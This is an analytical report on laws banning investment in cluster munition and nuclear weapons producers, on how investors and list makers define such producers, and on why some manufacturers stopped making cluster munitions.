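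Italy appears under different dates because it legislated twice. Its 2011 law ratifying the treaty made it a crime to assist production "financially", a word that parliament added by amendment. Campaigners wanted a separate, more detailed law. A bill introduced in April 2010 proposed to ban all kinds of credit, guarantees and share purchases for manufacturers, with a published list of companies and an outside monitor appointed by the Bank of Italy. The deputy foreign minister said in 2013 that the government favoured passing it quickly, but the Chamber of Deputies did not approve it until October 2017, and the president then sent it back for changes to the penalties. According to the Monitor, Italy enacted its investment ban in 2021, 11 years after the bill was introduced. No political party seems to have campaigned against the bill, so the delay was probably due more to low priority than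 to opposition.

Only twelve countries have laws against investing in cluster munition producers, although 38 other governments regard such investment as prohibited. International obligations do not explain why so few have legislated. The Law Library of Congress found no rule of international law that would prevent a country from banning these investments, and no NATO commitment to permit them. NATO members Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain have such laws.

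### New Zealand's retirement funds in 2016

New Zealand's parliament passed its Cluster Munitions Prohibition Act unanimously in December 2009, after local campaigners persuaded it to add a clause on investment. The clause makes it an offence to provide or invest funds with the intention or knowledge that they will be used to develop or produce cluster munitions. The act defines funds as assets of every kind and has no exemption for index funds. A fund manager in 2010 might have thought it one of the strictest laws on such investments anywhere.

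Employers in New Zealand automatically enrol new workers in KiwiSaver, a retirement savings scheme. Workers who do not choose a fund go into a default fund run by a government-appointed provider. In August 2016 journalists reported that KiwiSaver providers, including default ones, had invested in companies linked to cluster munitions, landmines and nuclear weapons. New Zealand's sovereign wealth fund had already excluded such companies. Much of the KiwiSaver money had gone in through international index funds run by outside managers, so the providers had not picked the companies themselves.

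A provider could see from the index that it contained a manufacturer, but the offence requires knowledge that the invested funds "are to be used" for the weapon. If a provider had bought existing shares, its money went to a seller on the New York Stock Exchange. A prosecutor would have had to show that this money was going to pay for cluster munitions, which it almost certainly was not. A provider that had bought newly issued bonds would have been more exposed because the company received its money, but the company could have spent that money on anything.

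The case went to the police and to the Financial Markets Authority, which regulates KiwiSaver providers. The authority could question the providers about their investments, but the offence was criminal and so a matter for the police. No provider is known to have faced charges. The Dutch decree explicitly exempts index funds. In New Zealand, the law's knowledge requirement gave them much the same protection, although parliament had not decided that it should.

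Within weeks, several of the largest providers had sold the shares anyway or said they would move to index funds that excluded such companies. Their customers were angry, and because any KiwiSaver member can switch to a competitor, the bad publicity was more dangerous for them than for a Dutch pension fund whose members cannot switch. Since December 2021, the government's contracts with the providers of default funds have required those funds to exclude companies involved in illegal weapons, along with fossil fuel producers. Under such a contract, the government can appoint a different provider without having to prove what a fund manager knew.

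### Enforcement and its effects

There is no publicly known prosecution or fine under any of these laws. The surveys by PAX and the Law Library of Congress describe the penalties in detail but mention no case in which one was imposed. Most of the laws do not appoint anyone to look for violations, and the Swiss authorities planned to check only when they had reason to suspect an offence. Most of the laws are also worded so narrowly that many investments in manufacturers are not violations. The New Zealand episode makes it hard to attribute the lack of prosecutions to perfect compliance by funds.

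There is little evidence on whether the laws changed investors' behaviour, and it is mixed. According to the Law Library of Congress, the Spanish banks BBVA and Santander said that they stopped financing Spanish makers of cluster munitions and mines when the 2015 law came in. But it also reports that the two Spanish manufacturers, Instalaza and Maxam, had given up production when Spain signed the treaty in 2008, so the banks had little of this business left to end. In Switzerland, the campaign group BHRC found in 2015 that Swiss institutions had increased their investments in nuclear weapon producers since the ban took effect in 2013. Rising share prices would have increased the value of the holdings even if nobody had bought more. Still, one would expect such an increase under a law that allows share purchases.

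Exclusion has also spread to countries without such laws. The Monitor lists 17 treaty members where financial institutions have acted to stop investing in cluster munition manufacturers, and nine of them have no investment ban: Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Japan, Norway and Sweden. Germany, Japan and Sweden deny that the treaty forbids such investment. Banks in those countries may have been responding to campaigners, customers or the ban on the weapon itself. A national law may still make exclusion more uniform and harder to reverse.

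### Switzerland's vote in 2020

In Switzerland, the Group for a Switzerland without an Army and the Young Greens looked beyond cluster munitions and collected enough signatures to force a national vote on banning the financing of arms manufacturers in general. Their proposal would have amended the constitution to stop the Swiss National Bank, foundations and pension funds from investing in any company that earned more than 5 percent of its turnover from war material. The government would also have had to press for similar rules for banks and insurers.

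Supporters argued that Swiss money was fuelling wars that people fled to Europe to escape, and that this did not suit a neutral country with a humanitarian tradition. They also thought it contradictory to ask people to save for old age by investing in companies that profited from killing. Because occupational pensions are compulsory for most Swiss employees, savers could not easily withdraw their money.

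The government and the majority in parliament opposed the proposal. They argued that it would not reduce global demand for weapons, would interfere with the central bank's independence, and would cost pension funds money by limiting their investments and forcing them to check thousands of companies. Index funds would have been a particular problem, because a broad index contains aircraft makers and engineering groups that earn more than 5 percent of their turnover from arms. Opponents also feared the proposal would hurt Swiss industrial suppliers that sold some parts to defence companies.

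They added that Swiss law already prohibited the financing of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines. That overstated the ban, which leaves ordinary purchases of a manufacturer's shares legal. Voters who relied on this claim may have believed their pension funds had to avoid the manufacturers.

On 29 November 2020, 57.5 percent of Swiss voters rejected the proposal. As a constitutional amendment, it also needed a majority of the cantons, but only Geneva, Neuchâtel, Jura and Basel-Stadt accepted it. We cannot infer from this result how the Swiss would have voted on a ban limited to cluster munition manufacturers, because the proposal also covered companies making rifles and tanks for the Swiss army. Still, more than two in five voters supported a rule far broader than any of the 12 national laws.

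## Deciding which companies count as weapons producers

A bank that wants to stop financing banned weapons has to know which companies make them, and most of those companies also make other things. Airbus had revenue of €73.4 billion in 2025, mostly from airliners, but it also co-owns the two companies that build France's nuclear missiles. Boeing sells airliners too, and it repairs guidance equipment for American nuclear missiles. A producer is a company that an exclusion rule treats as making a weapon or its key components. Whether Airbus or Boeing counts as one depends on the rule's wording and the evidence its writers accept.

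Investors who want to avoid nuclear weapons producers can consult several lists. *Investing in the Arms Race* (Muñoz and Snyder, 2026), written for PAX and ICAN, names 25 companies. Norway's oil fund, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, has excluded 14 companies over nuclear weapons, according to *Argumentasjonsnotat 2025* (2025), a Norwegian briefing that argues for stricter rules. An independent Council on Ethics advises the fund by assessing companies against its ethical rules. MSCI (2025), which compiles share indices and sells data on companies, listed 18 producers but has since shortened its list.

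### Any involvement or a share of revenue

The strictest rule excludes a company for any involvement, while others set a minimum share of revenue. Vision Super, an Australian pension fund, uses both kinds of rule. Its *Exclusion list definitions* excludes companies with any revenue from "controversial weapons", the finance industry's term for weapons that investors exclude as a class. Here the term covers cluster munitions, landmines and several others. For nuclear weapons, the threshold is 5 percent of revenue.

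Boeing would probably pass a 5 percent test. Muñoz and Snyder describe contracts worth up to about $615 million in total for its work on the Minuteman III (the American land-based nuclear missile), a nuclear cruise missile and the B61-12 nuclear bomb. Even if Boeing had earned all of that in 2025, it would have been only 0.7 percent of the company's $89.5 billion revenue that year, and some of the contracts run for eight years or more.

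Under a threshold of 5 percent of revenue, Boeing could earn almost $4.5 billion a year from nuclear weapons before an investor had to exclude it. BWX Technologies, which makes reactors for nuclear-armed submarines and leads the venture that runs the main American warhead assembly plant, would reach the threshold at $160 million. A revenue threshold measures the weapon's share of a company's revenue, but campaigners would rather know how important the company is to producing the weapon.

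A revenue test works even less well for Airbus. Under the usual accounting rules, a company that shares control of a joint venture reports its share of the venture's profit but leaves the venture's sales out of its own revenue. A screen based on Airbus's reported revenue could therefore miss both missile programmes.

### Key components and ordinary parts

A rule limited to nuclear warheads would not exclude Airbus, whose joint ventures build missiles. The oil fund's rule is broader and covers companies that develop or produce weapons or their key components. Deciding which components are key is hard. The Council on Ethics pointed out in its annual report for 2015, quoted by the Norwegian pension company KLP, that every component presumably does something necessary, or it would not be in the weapon.

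One approach is to ask whether a component has other uses. The Council on Ethics treats missiles whose only purpose is to deliver nuclear warheads as key components, and it counted Airbus as a producer on that basis. ISS's *Controversial Weapons Research Methodology* (2017) separately records whether a component is key and whether the manufacturer designed it specifically for the weapon. The answers can differ, since a bracket made for one missile may be trivial while a standard chip may be indispensable.

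Companies that make parts with ordinary uses are usually the first to be left off a list of weapons producers. Moog, an American engineering company, advertises a steering system for the Trident, the American and British submarine-launched missile, but the system also works in devices unrelated to nuclear weapons. Muñoz and Snyder put Moog on a watchlist of companies that investors should look at more closely, along with Atos and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose supercomputers simulate nuclear explosions.

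Whether Boeing counts as a nuclear weapons producer depends on which product the investor looks at. The B-52 bomber can carry both ordinary and nuclear bombs, so a rule that exempts dual-use products would clear a company that only maintained such bombers. However, Boeing also makes a guided tail kit for the B61-12, a nuclear bomb.

### Submarines and repair work

Missiles carry most nuclear weapons, and many of those missiles are on submarines. Since 2023, PAX and ICAN have counted companies that build or maintain nuclear-armed submarines as weapons producers, because these vessels exist to launch nuclear weapons. The oil fund made a similar judgement in September 2024, when it excluded General Dynamics and the Indian engineering group Larsen & Toubro for their part in building such submarines. Counting submarine work makes no difference to Airbus or Boeing, but it matters a great deal to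 Rolls-Royce, which is helping to develop and build the propulsion system for Britain's next nuclear-armed submarines.

Much of the industry's work is keeping old weapons in service. The nuclear ban treaty prohibits possession and stockpiling as well as production, so Muñoz and Snyder also count companies whose services help a state keep its arsenal. A rule limited to production would leave out most of Boeing's Minuteman III contracts, which are largely for engineering, repairs and testing. Boeing would still count as a producer because of the tail kits. Airbus would count under either rule, since one of its joint ventures, ArianeGroup, is designing a new version of the M51, France's submarine-launched missile.

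The oil fund counts maintenance too. In January 2018 it announced that it had excluded the British arms company BAE Systems for maintaining and upgrading Trident and Minuteman III missiles. According to The Independent's *World's largest wealth fund pulls out of BAE systems over nuclear weapons*, BAE's website said the company did not "provide or manufacture nuclear weapons". Both positions could be correct if "manufacture" means building new weapons.

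### Subsidiaries and joint ventures

Airbus builds no nuclear missiles under its own name. It owns half of ArianeGroup, the main contractor for the M51, and the French engine maker Safran owns the other half. Airbus also owns 37.5 percent of MBDA, whose French arm makes the ASMPA, a nuclear cruise missile that French aircraft carry. BAE owns another 37.5 percent of MBDA, and the Italian company Leonardo owns 25 percent.

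The Belgian and Dutch laws on cluster munitions extend to any company that owns more than half of a manufacturer. An investor who applied that test to France's missiles would exclude ArianeGroup and MBDA but none of their owners. This would be odd, because neither joint venture is publicly traded and most investors' money is in the owners.

The oil fund's rule covers production by a company itself or by entities it controls, and the fund has treated shared control as sufficient. According to KLP, BAE's first exclusion, from 2006 to 2013, rested on its joint control of MBDA. Airbus is a producer under this test. The test is harder to apply to Leonardo, which has the smallest stake in MBDA, at 25 percent. The fund excluded Leonardo, then called Finmeccanica, in 2006. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New decisions about the Government Pension Fund Global* reports that the Norwegian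 finance ministry lifted that exclusion together with BAE's.

Some investors count any ownership link. Sustainalytics, another data provider, notes that an investor can extend an exclusion to subsidiaries and even to parents, with or without a minimum stake. Counting any link would include Airbus and Leonardo, but it could also include a holding company that owns a few percent of a producer. Boeing does its nuclear work itself, so ownership tests do not affect it. Honeywell, a conglomerate that also makes aircraft equipment and building controls, does some of its nuclear work through a wholly owned subsidiary, so any rule that includes subsidiaries covers it. That subsidiary runs Sandia National Laboratories, where engineers design parts of American warheads.

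### Past, present and future work

Honeywell has been on the oil fund's exclusion list since January 2006, but the reason has changed. According to *Argumentasjonsnotat 2025*, the fund first excluded Honeywell for work on nuclear testing that later seemed to have ended. By 2016 the Council based its case on Honeywell's share in a joint venture that produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that American warheads need. Muñoz and Snyder do not name Honeywell among the venture's current owners, but they list it as a partner in the consortium that runs the Nevada nuclear test site, in addition to its work at Sandia. If the fund had considered only the original reason, it might have readmitted Honeywell while the company was still working on warheads.

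In a similar case, the fund excluded Airbus, then called EADS, for making cluster munitions through a company called TDA. According to the Council on Ethics (2006), EADS wrote in March 2006 that it no longer owned TDA. The Council agreed that cluster munitions were no longer a reason to exclude EADS, but kept it out because of its nuclear missiles. Lockheed Martin later stayed on the list in the same way, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Weapons producers remain excluded from the Government (Norway)*.

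A company can also sell or spin off the weapons work, as the South Korean group Hanwha did with its cluster munitions business. The seller may then come off the list even though production continues. In September 2024 the American engineering firm Jacobs spun off the division that helped run the Nevada test site, and the division merged into Amentum, a government contractor. PAX and ICAN moved Jacobs to their watchlist and put Amentum on the list in its place. *Argumentasjonsnotat 2025* still lists Jacobs among the oil fund's exclusions.

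Future work is the hardest to judge because the company has not done it yet. In 2018 the Israeli company Elbit Systems was about to take over IMI, which made cluster munitions. Stop Explosive Investments left Elbit off its list of producers but asked investors to sell their shares unless Elbit promised to end production once the takeover was complete. A signed contract makes the judgment easier. MBDA is already developing the ASN4G, a cruise missile due to enter service in France in 2035, so a rule that covers development makes Airbus a producer of the missile about a decade before then.

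### Evidence and who supplies it

Governments keep much of this work secret, so Muñoz and Snyder rely on official public information such as contract notices, annual reports and company websites. The United States publishes far more than most nuclear-armed states, which helps explain why 15 of the 25 companies are American. China has one company on the list and Russia has none. Muñoz and Snyder explain that the Russian state owns or controls the country's known manufacturers, that they found no private financing for these companies, and that there is too little public information about other parts of the arsenal.

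Companies supply some of the evidence, and list makers differ in how far they trust it. Stop Explosive Investments removed the American arms makers Textron and Orbital ATK from its cluster munitions list in 2018 after they said publicly that they had stopped production. Larsen & Toubro has said since 2021 that it makes no nuclear weapons, components or delivery systems. But until at least March 2023, its website described a launch system it had designed and produced for a nuclear-capable Indian missile. Muñoz and Snyder considered the company's current role too unclear for a full listing, but the oil fund excluded it.

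The Council on Ethics accepts less proof than a criminal court would. Its *Recommendation on exclusion* (2005) proposed excluding seven companies, including Boeing, Honeywell and BAE, because they were "presumed to be involved" in producing nuclear weapons. A lower standard makes sense because a mistaken exclusion harms a company much less than a conviction would. It can still be unfair to a company that has stopped producing the weapons, especially when decisions are slow. According to the Council's *Fluor Corp., Huntington Ingalls Industries Inc., Honeywell International Inc* (2018), the Council recommended on 22 April 2016 that the fund keep Honeywell out, but the fund did not publish its decision until 16 January 2018.

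### Three lists compared

MSCI's Screened Indexes, a family of share indices that leave out certain industries, used to exclude companies with almost any role in nuclear weapons, including dual-use parts and support services. In February 2026, MSCI narrowed the rule to companies that make warheads, whole nuclear missiles, or components developed or significantly modified exclusively for them (MSCI 2026). The last column of the table is based on applying the new wording to MSCI's November 2025 descriptions of each company's work, so its results are likely but not confirmed.

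| Company | PAX and ICAN, April 2026 | Oil fund, January 2025 | MSCI before February 2026 | MSCI since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Listed | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Honeywell | Listed | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Boeing | Listed | Excluded | Excluded | Passes nuclear screen |
| BAE Systems | Listed | Excluded | Excluded | Appears to pass |
| RTX | Listed | Held | Excluded | Excluded |
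| Rolls-Royce | Listed | Held | Excluded | Passes |
| Thales | Listed | Held | Excluded | Passes |
| Leonardo | Listed | Held | Excluded | Passes |
| Jacobs | Watchlist | Excluded | Not listed | Not listed |
| Larsen & Toubro | Watchlist | Excluded | Not listed | Not listed |

Twelve of the oil fund's 14 exclusions are also on the PAX and ICAN list, and the other two are on its watchlist. The disagreement is mostly about the 13 companies that only PAX and ICAN list. Listing some of these is of little use to a fund that buys shares. Bechtel, for example, is a private family company, so the fund has no shares to sell, but banks have lent it $2.5 billion. Draper, a non-profit laboratory, has more than $5.1 billion in contracts for Trident guidance systems, but PAX and ICAN put it on the watchlist instead of the main list because it takes no money from outside investors.

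The oil fund owned shares in seven of the 13 on 1 January 2025, worth about 43 billion kroner. The largest holdings were 19.4 billion in RTX, the American arms and aircraft engine group formerly called Raytheon Technologies, and 15.2 billion in Rolls-Royce. The fund could hold these shares partly because its rule covers only companies that develop or produce a weapon or a key component, while PAX and ICAN include companies whose goods and services specifically contribute to making or keeping nuclear weapons. A submarine's propulsion system is less directly connected to the warhead than the missile is. According to *Argumentasjonsnotat 2025*, RTX's work includes communications systems for use in a nuclear war and launch equipment for the Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III.

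Wording only partly explains these holdings. The fund excluded Boeing partly for its work on communications between missile silos and command centres, which resembles RTX's work. It also excluded General Dynamics over submarines and, in 2006, RTX's predecessor, United Technologies. The Council assesses companies one at a time, so the fund may own RTX or Rolls-Royce without the Council having examined and cleared their current work. The fund is also unlikely to exclude them soon, because Norway's parliament suspended exclusion decisions in November 2025 while it reviews the rules.

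MSCI's treatment of Boeing shows how much screening results depend on the underlying data. MSCI described Boeing's involvement only as "dual-use delivery platforms", so the company passes the narrower nuclear screen, although other screens excluded it from the index in MSCI's simulation. That description is hard to reconcile with Boeing's work on B61-12 tail kits and Minuteman guidance. MSCI's November 2025 proposal would have excluded BAE for making platforms that carry only nuclear weapons, but the adopted rule does not mention such platforms, so BAE may no longer be excluded on that ground.

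Whether a company is excluded also depends on the date of the list. An investor who looked up Thales, the French defence electronics company, in MSCI's data in 2025 would have found it excluded, but the 2026 rule probably lets it in. The oil fund held 2.9 billion kroner of its shares at the start of 2025. MSCI recorded only components for delivery platforms, while the briefing *Argumentasjonsnotat 2025* reports that Thales supplies parts for French nuclear missiles. If the briefing is right, Thales might fail even MSCI's narrower test. However, the briefing is not always reliable on dates. It dates the nuclear exclusion of Airbus to 1 January 2006, but the Council moved Airbus to nuclear grounds only after receiving the letter of March 2006.

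Another approach is to judge the country instead of the product. In May 2026, MSCI (2026) began basing the nuclear exclusion in a different index family on whether a country has signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. France and the United States have signed it, so Airbus and Boeing would presumably pass, while an Indian manufacturer would not. EU finance rules do not list nuclear weapons as prohibited weapons.

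### Loans to the parent company

A bank that excludes only the company making a weapon can still lend to its parent. For example, a bank that refused to deal with MBDA and ArianeGroup could join a loan to Airbus, a parent of both, without breaking its own rule. Muñoz and Snyder count almost $8.4 billion in bank loans to Airbus and object that money lent to a parent supports the whole group. Restricting the loan to civilian projects does not solve this, because the loan can free the group's own money for weapons. Suppose a group has €200 million in cash and wants to build a missile plant and a helicopter plant, each costing €200 million. A bank lends it €200 million for helicopters only. The group obeys the contract and spends its own cash on the missile plant. Without the loan, it could have built only one of the two.

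This argument is strongest when the parent puts money into the weapons business. Airbus may not, because the French government pays ArianeGroup to build the M51, and a profitable joint venture normally sends money to its owners. Refusing Airbus a loan might then have little effect on the missile budget. The refusal could still give Airbus a reason to leave the joint venture, since its airliner business is worth far more than its share in ArianeGroup. A bank that excludes only the joint venture gives up that leverage but keeps a large customer.

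## Companies that stopped making cluster munitions

Seven of the eight manufacturers named in the 2009 report by IKV Pax Christi and Netwerk Vlaanderen have since stopped making cluster munitions or sold the business, although no treaty obliged any of the eight to stop. Stop Explosive Investments' *Arms companies that have ceased the production of cluster munitions* lists six that stopped between 2009 and 2018: Roketsan, L-3 Communications, Lockheed Martin, Singapore Technologies Engineering, Textron and Orbital ATK, the successor to Alliant Techsystems. Hanwha passed its cluster munitions business to a separate company, leaving Poongsan as the only one of the eight still in the business.

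PAX, which leads the Stop Explosive Investments campaign, attributes the American companies' decisions to stop production "at least partly" to pressure from the financial sector. Both sides have an interest in the explanation, PAX in crediting that pressure and the companies in denying it.

### Singapore Technologies Engineering

Singapore Technologies Engineering made an artillery shell with 64 submunitions and a mortar round with 25. Norway's oil fund excluded the company after the 2002 legal opinion on landmines, and PAX listed it as a cluster munition producer from 2009.

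On 11 November 2015 the company's chief executive, Tan Pheng Hock, wrote to PAX that it no longer designed, made or sold anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions or their key components. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, he explained that "we often get asked by the investment community" about cluster munitions. Textron and Hanwha did not link their exits to investors' questions as directly.

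However, the company may have had few sales left to lose. It told the Monitor in 2010 that it made no cluster munitions for export, and Singapore had banned exports indefinitely in 2008. Singapore's own armed forces were therefore the only likely buyer. In 2016 a government representative said Singapore did not intend to replace its cluster munitions as they expired. If the military had already decided this by 2015, the company stopped making a product that nobody was going to order. Investors' questions would then explain why it published a statement, but not why production ended. The date of the last order would help settle this, but neither the company nor the government seems to have published it.

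Government policy is harder to assess. Eight days before Tan's letter, Singapore voted for a UN resolution supporting the convention, and *Singapore's Explanation of Vote After Voting on Resolution L.49.Rev.1* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2015) cites the export moratorium as a sign of that support. But the government kept its stockpile and still called a blanket ban "counterproductive" in 2021. It has never promised that Singapore will not make the weapon again. There is no sign that the government ordered the company to stop.

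The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation 21 December 2015 to revoke the exclusion of Singapore Technologies Engineering* (2018) is dated only 40 days after the company's letter. A company that has already lost its customer has good reason to write such a letter if it can get off an exclusion list that fast. The company's exit from production seems to have lasted, since a Singaporean officer confirmed to the Monitor in 2018 that it no longer made cluster munitions.

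### Textron

Textron is an American conglomerate that makes Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters. It also made the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb that scatters submunitions designed to pierce the thin armour on top of a tank. It resembles the anti-armour munitions that the treaty exempts but does not meet all the conditions for exemption.

Customers had ordered more than 8,200 of these bombs by the end of 2015, according to Textron. The US Air Force was an important customer, but the United States had budgeted no new money for the weapon since 2007 (Abramson and Jensen, 2016, *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*). New business had to come from abroad, and the US government announced deals with India, Oman, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

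Those sales needed approval from the executive branch and Congress. American policy allowed the export of cluster munitions only if less than 1 percent of the submunitions failed, and the government claimed that only Textron's met this standard. In 2015 a Saudi-led coalition dropped the bombs in Yemen, where human rights researchers found submunitions that had not scattered or exploded. In May 2016 the press reported that the White House had suspended cluster munition transfers to Saudi Arabia. In June the House of Representatives voted 216 to 204 against an amendment to block the transfers.

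On 30 August Textron announced that it would stop making the weapon. Textron's *Form 8-K* (2016), a notice to the American securities regulator, attributes the decision to "reduced orders" and adds that the "current political environment" had made export approvals hard to obtain. It does not mention shareholders or lenders. Textron expected charges of $110 million to $140 million, but that sum also covered cuts in other businesses.

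Campaigners attributed Textron's exit to years of pressure. Wareham (2016), in *Statement during the Open Society Foundations' Event*, describes a "constant barrage of questions" to manufacturers from activists, investment analysts and journalists. In Textron's home city of Providence, protesters tried to deliver a petition with more than 3,000 signatures, and police arrested three activists who had chained themselves to the company's front doors. Stop Explosive Investments, in *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions*, counted 49 financial institutions with $12.4 billion in Textron and said financial pressure had likely affected the decision.

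Better evidence for this comes from outside the campaign. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Last US cluster bomb maker ending production* reports that the Barclays analyst Carter Copeland told clients the weapon had limited the "ownability" of Textron shares among foreign funds. He thought that dropping it could bring in more European investors. Exclusion therefore probably did hurt Textron, though Copeland's comments don't show whether the board cared.

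The timing suggests that lost orders mattered more than exclusion by investors. PAX had listed Textron since 2009, and the company kept making the weapon for seven years. It announced that it would stop three months after the Saudi suspension. Exclusion may still have made the board less willing to wait for a friendlier administration, since a product that barely sells is easier to drop if it also keeps investors away. Customers also had alternatives. Byron Callan, a defence analyst quoted in Defense Daily, expected exports to shift to single-warhead weapons such as Raytheon's Small Diameter Bomb.

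Campaigners probably helped to end production, mainly by documenting the failures in Yemen. Their findings put pressure on the White House, which controlled Textron's access to its customers. That is a success for the campaign against cluster munitions, but we can learn little from it about whether divestment works.

Orbital ATK supplied the rocket motor for Textron's weapon and made its last delivery in 2016. Its exit therefore followed from the same lack of orders, so counting it as a second success for divestment would be misleading. Both companies kept some ties to cluster munitions. Stop Explosive Investments found that in 2018 Textron still had contracts to support the American stockpile and to help the Indian air force with flight tests. Northrop Grumman, which bought Orbital ATK that June, took over a contract to test ageing American cluster bombs.

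Reputation explains Northrop's later behaviour better than it explains Textron's. Human Rights Watch (2021) describes Northrop distancing itself from cluster munitions, and its chief executive, Kathy Warden, reportedly spoke of being "thoughtful about potential human rights implications". By then Northrop had no production to lose, and for a company of its size, even mild embarrassment could outweigh the value of a testing contract.

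### Hanwha

The South Korean conglomerate Hanwha makes explosives, weapons and solar panels. It confirmed to the oil fund in 2007 that it made cluster munitions, and in 2011 it produced 42,800 submunitions for artillery shells. In 2017 it applied for a patent on a self-destruct fuze for submunitions, which suggests that it still expected the business to continue.

On 30 July 2020 Hanwha announced that it would move its cluster munitions work into a new company, Korea Defense Industry (KDI). Hwang reports in *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Spins Off Dispersed Munitions Business in Defense Sector* that Hanwha expected this to remove uncertainty over international safety and environmental standards. Hwang also mentions investors' growing interest in environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors.

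Hanwha first planned to keep KDI as a subsidiary. PAX would still have counted Hanwha as a producer, because its definition includes companies that make the weapon through a subsidiary. Instead, Hanwha sold 312,000 of its 400,000 KDI shares for 7.8 billion won, or about $7 million. Park, in *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Sells Stake in Cluster Munitions Business*, identifies the buyer as Defense K, a company set up mainly by employees who were moving to KDI. Hanwha planned to give the remaining shares to those employees as part of their compensation for moving. At that price, the whole of KDI, with about 220 employees, was worth only 10 billion won, so Hanwha either expected the business to earn very little or badly wanted to be rid of it.

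Some evidence suggests that exclusion was losing Hanwha business elsewhere. Hwang reports in *Kim Dong-kwan Accelerates ESG Management* that Hanwha Solutions, the group's solar company, tried to do business with Dutch financial firms in 2018 but gave up. The article links the group's difficulties abroad to cluster munitions and says Hanwha reportedly chose a full sale because of disadvantages in overseas sales. The Dutch investment ban covers manufacturers and their majority owners, so it may not have applied to a sister company such as Hanwha Solutions. If the Dutch firms backed out, they may have been more cautious than the law required. But much of the article is about Hanwha's environmentally friendly corporate gifts, and it names no source for these claims about Hanwha's business abroad.

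Weak demand could also explain the low price. A defence ministry official quoted in Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Korea, Republic of* said that no South Korean company produced cluster munitions in 2020, and the government had said the same about 2016. But the government had not turned against the weapon, since the sale needed its approval and kept the staff and their skills in a company that could take new orders. Komachine's *Korea Defense Industry*, a trade directory entry, still describes KDI as a specialist in guided and unguided "scatterable munition systems". The entry shows what KDI offers for sale, but not whether it has made any cluster munitions since the split.

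It is unclear whether the big investors readmitted Hanwha. PAX says later information "suggests" that Hanwha has stopped production, but PAX's last list of producers, from 2018, still includes the company. Hanwha has also reorganised since then, and Janes reports that it planned to merge Hanwha Corporation's missile, rocket and munitions business into Hanwha Aerospace. An investor reconsidering the group would need to check Hanwha Aerospace too, including its rocket launchers, because in 2018 some warheads available for Hanwha's Chunmoo launcher reportedly contained submunitions.

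Of the three exits, Hanwha's best supports the theory that exclusion changes companies. Hanwha had a large civilian business abroad and gave up a small munitions line that was hindering it. But exclusion changed who owned the production line and may not have reduced production.

### What would settle the question

A yearly record of orders for each weapon would be the most useful evidence, because a company that stopped while orders were still strong could not have stopped for lack of buyers. But Textron reported revenue only for its whole defence systems division, and the South Korean official would not say whether the country had exported any cluster munitions in 2020. Board minutes could show whether directors discussed exclusion, but companies rarely publish them.

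Comparing Hanwha and Poongsan provides a little more evidence. Both are South Korean, sold to the same government and appeared on the same PAX lists. Hanwha sold its cluster munitions business. Poongsan told PAX in 2016 that it had stopped making two types of shell, but it was still advertising a third in 2017. Exclusion may have mattered more to Hanwha because it was trying to sell solar panels in Europe. With only two companies, though, this could easily be a coincidence.

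LIG Nex1, another South Korean arms maker, started mass production of the Sea Dragon, a ship-launched missile with a cluster warhead, in 2017. PAX had been campaigning for eight years by then, and several foreign funds owned LIG Nex1 shares. The South Korean navy wanted the missile, and the prospect of exclusion did not stop the company from making it. In all these cases, companies continued or began production where a government was buying, and the clearest exits came where orders had stopped. Exclusion may have hastened some exits, but there is no good example of it making a company give up a weapon that was selling well.

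### What the PAX reports counted

PAX and its partners published nine editions of their report on cluster munition finance between 2009 and 2018. The table gives figures from four of them.

| Edition | Producers listed | Institutions financing them | Sum | Institutions with exclusion policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 8 | 136 | about $21 billion | 30 |
| 2016 | – | 158 | $28 billion | – |
| 2017 | 6 | 166 | $31 billion | 88 |
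| 2018 | 7 | 88 | $8.7 billion | 110 |

The 2016 figures come from Common Dreams. Like the 2009 figures, the later ones count money for whole companies, so they are useful mainly for comparing editions.

The drop in 2018 came mostly from PAX removing Textron and Orbital ATK from its list of producers, rather than from divestment. Investors had nearly $25 billion in the two companies, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*. That is more than the entire drop. Of the 104 institutions that disappeared from the list of investors, 63 were removed because their investments were in those two companies. Another 26 had made loans or provided investment banking services that were now too old to count. Only the remaining 15, whose holdings had fallen below PAX's reporting threshold, may have sold anything.

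The growth in exclusion policies is more convincing, although 62 of the 110 policies in 2018 had gaps. Investors in countries that belong to the treaty also pulled back. In 2017, while both American companies were still on the list, Stop Explosive Investments reported that the number of such investors had fallen by two-thirds since 2009. By 2018 only seven were left, including the oil fund, which had $4.4 million invested.

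### Who makes cluster munitions now

Eighteen countries have not given up producing cluster munitions, but the companies making them today are much harder to identify. The table starts from PAX's 2018 list and replaces Hanwha with KDI.

| Company | Country | Owners | Evidence of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norinco | China | State | Several kinds of rocket, shell and bomb since 2008 |
| China Aerospace Science and Industry | China | State | Rockets and missiles with cluster warheads since 2008 |
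| Bharat Dynamics | India | Formerly all state; shares traded since March 2018 | Prithvi II missile, which can carry a cluster warhead |
| Avibras | Brazil | Private | Made cluster rockets after 2008; unclear by 2018 |
| LIG Nex1 | South Korea | Shares traded | Sea Dragon missile from 2017 |
| Poongsan | South Korea | Shares traded | Advertised a cluster shell in 2017 |
| KDI | South Korea | Employees | Offers such munitions; no confirmed production |

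PAX left out manufacturers for which it found no outside financing, and most of these were owned by a state or private individuals. PAX has since received information suggesting that Elbit, the new owner of the Israeli manufacturer IMI, stopped making cluster munitions.

Western investors have very little left to withdraw from these companies. The entries in PAX's 2018 list add up to about $5.1 billion from Chinese institutions and $2.8 billion from South Korean ones, together roughly nine-tenths of the total. American institutions accounted for about $450 million. The seven investors in treaty countries had $27.5 million between them, about 0.3 percent of the total.

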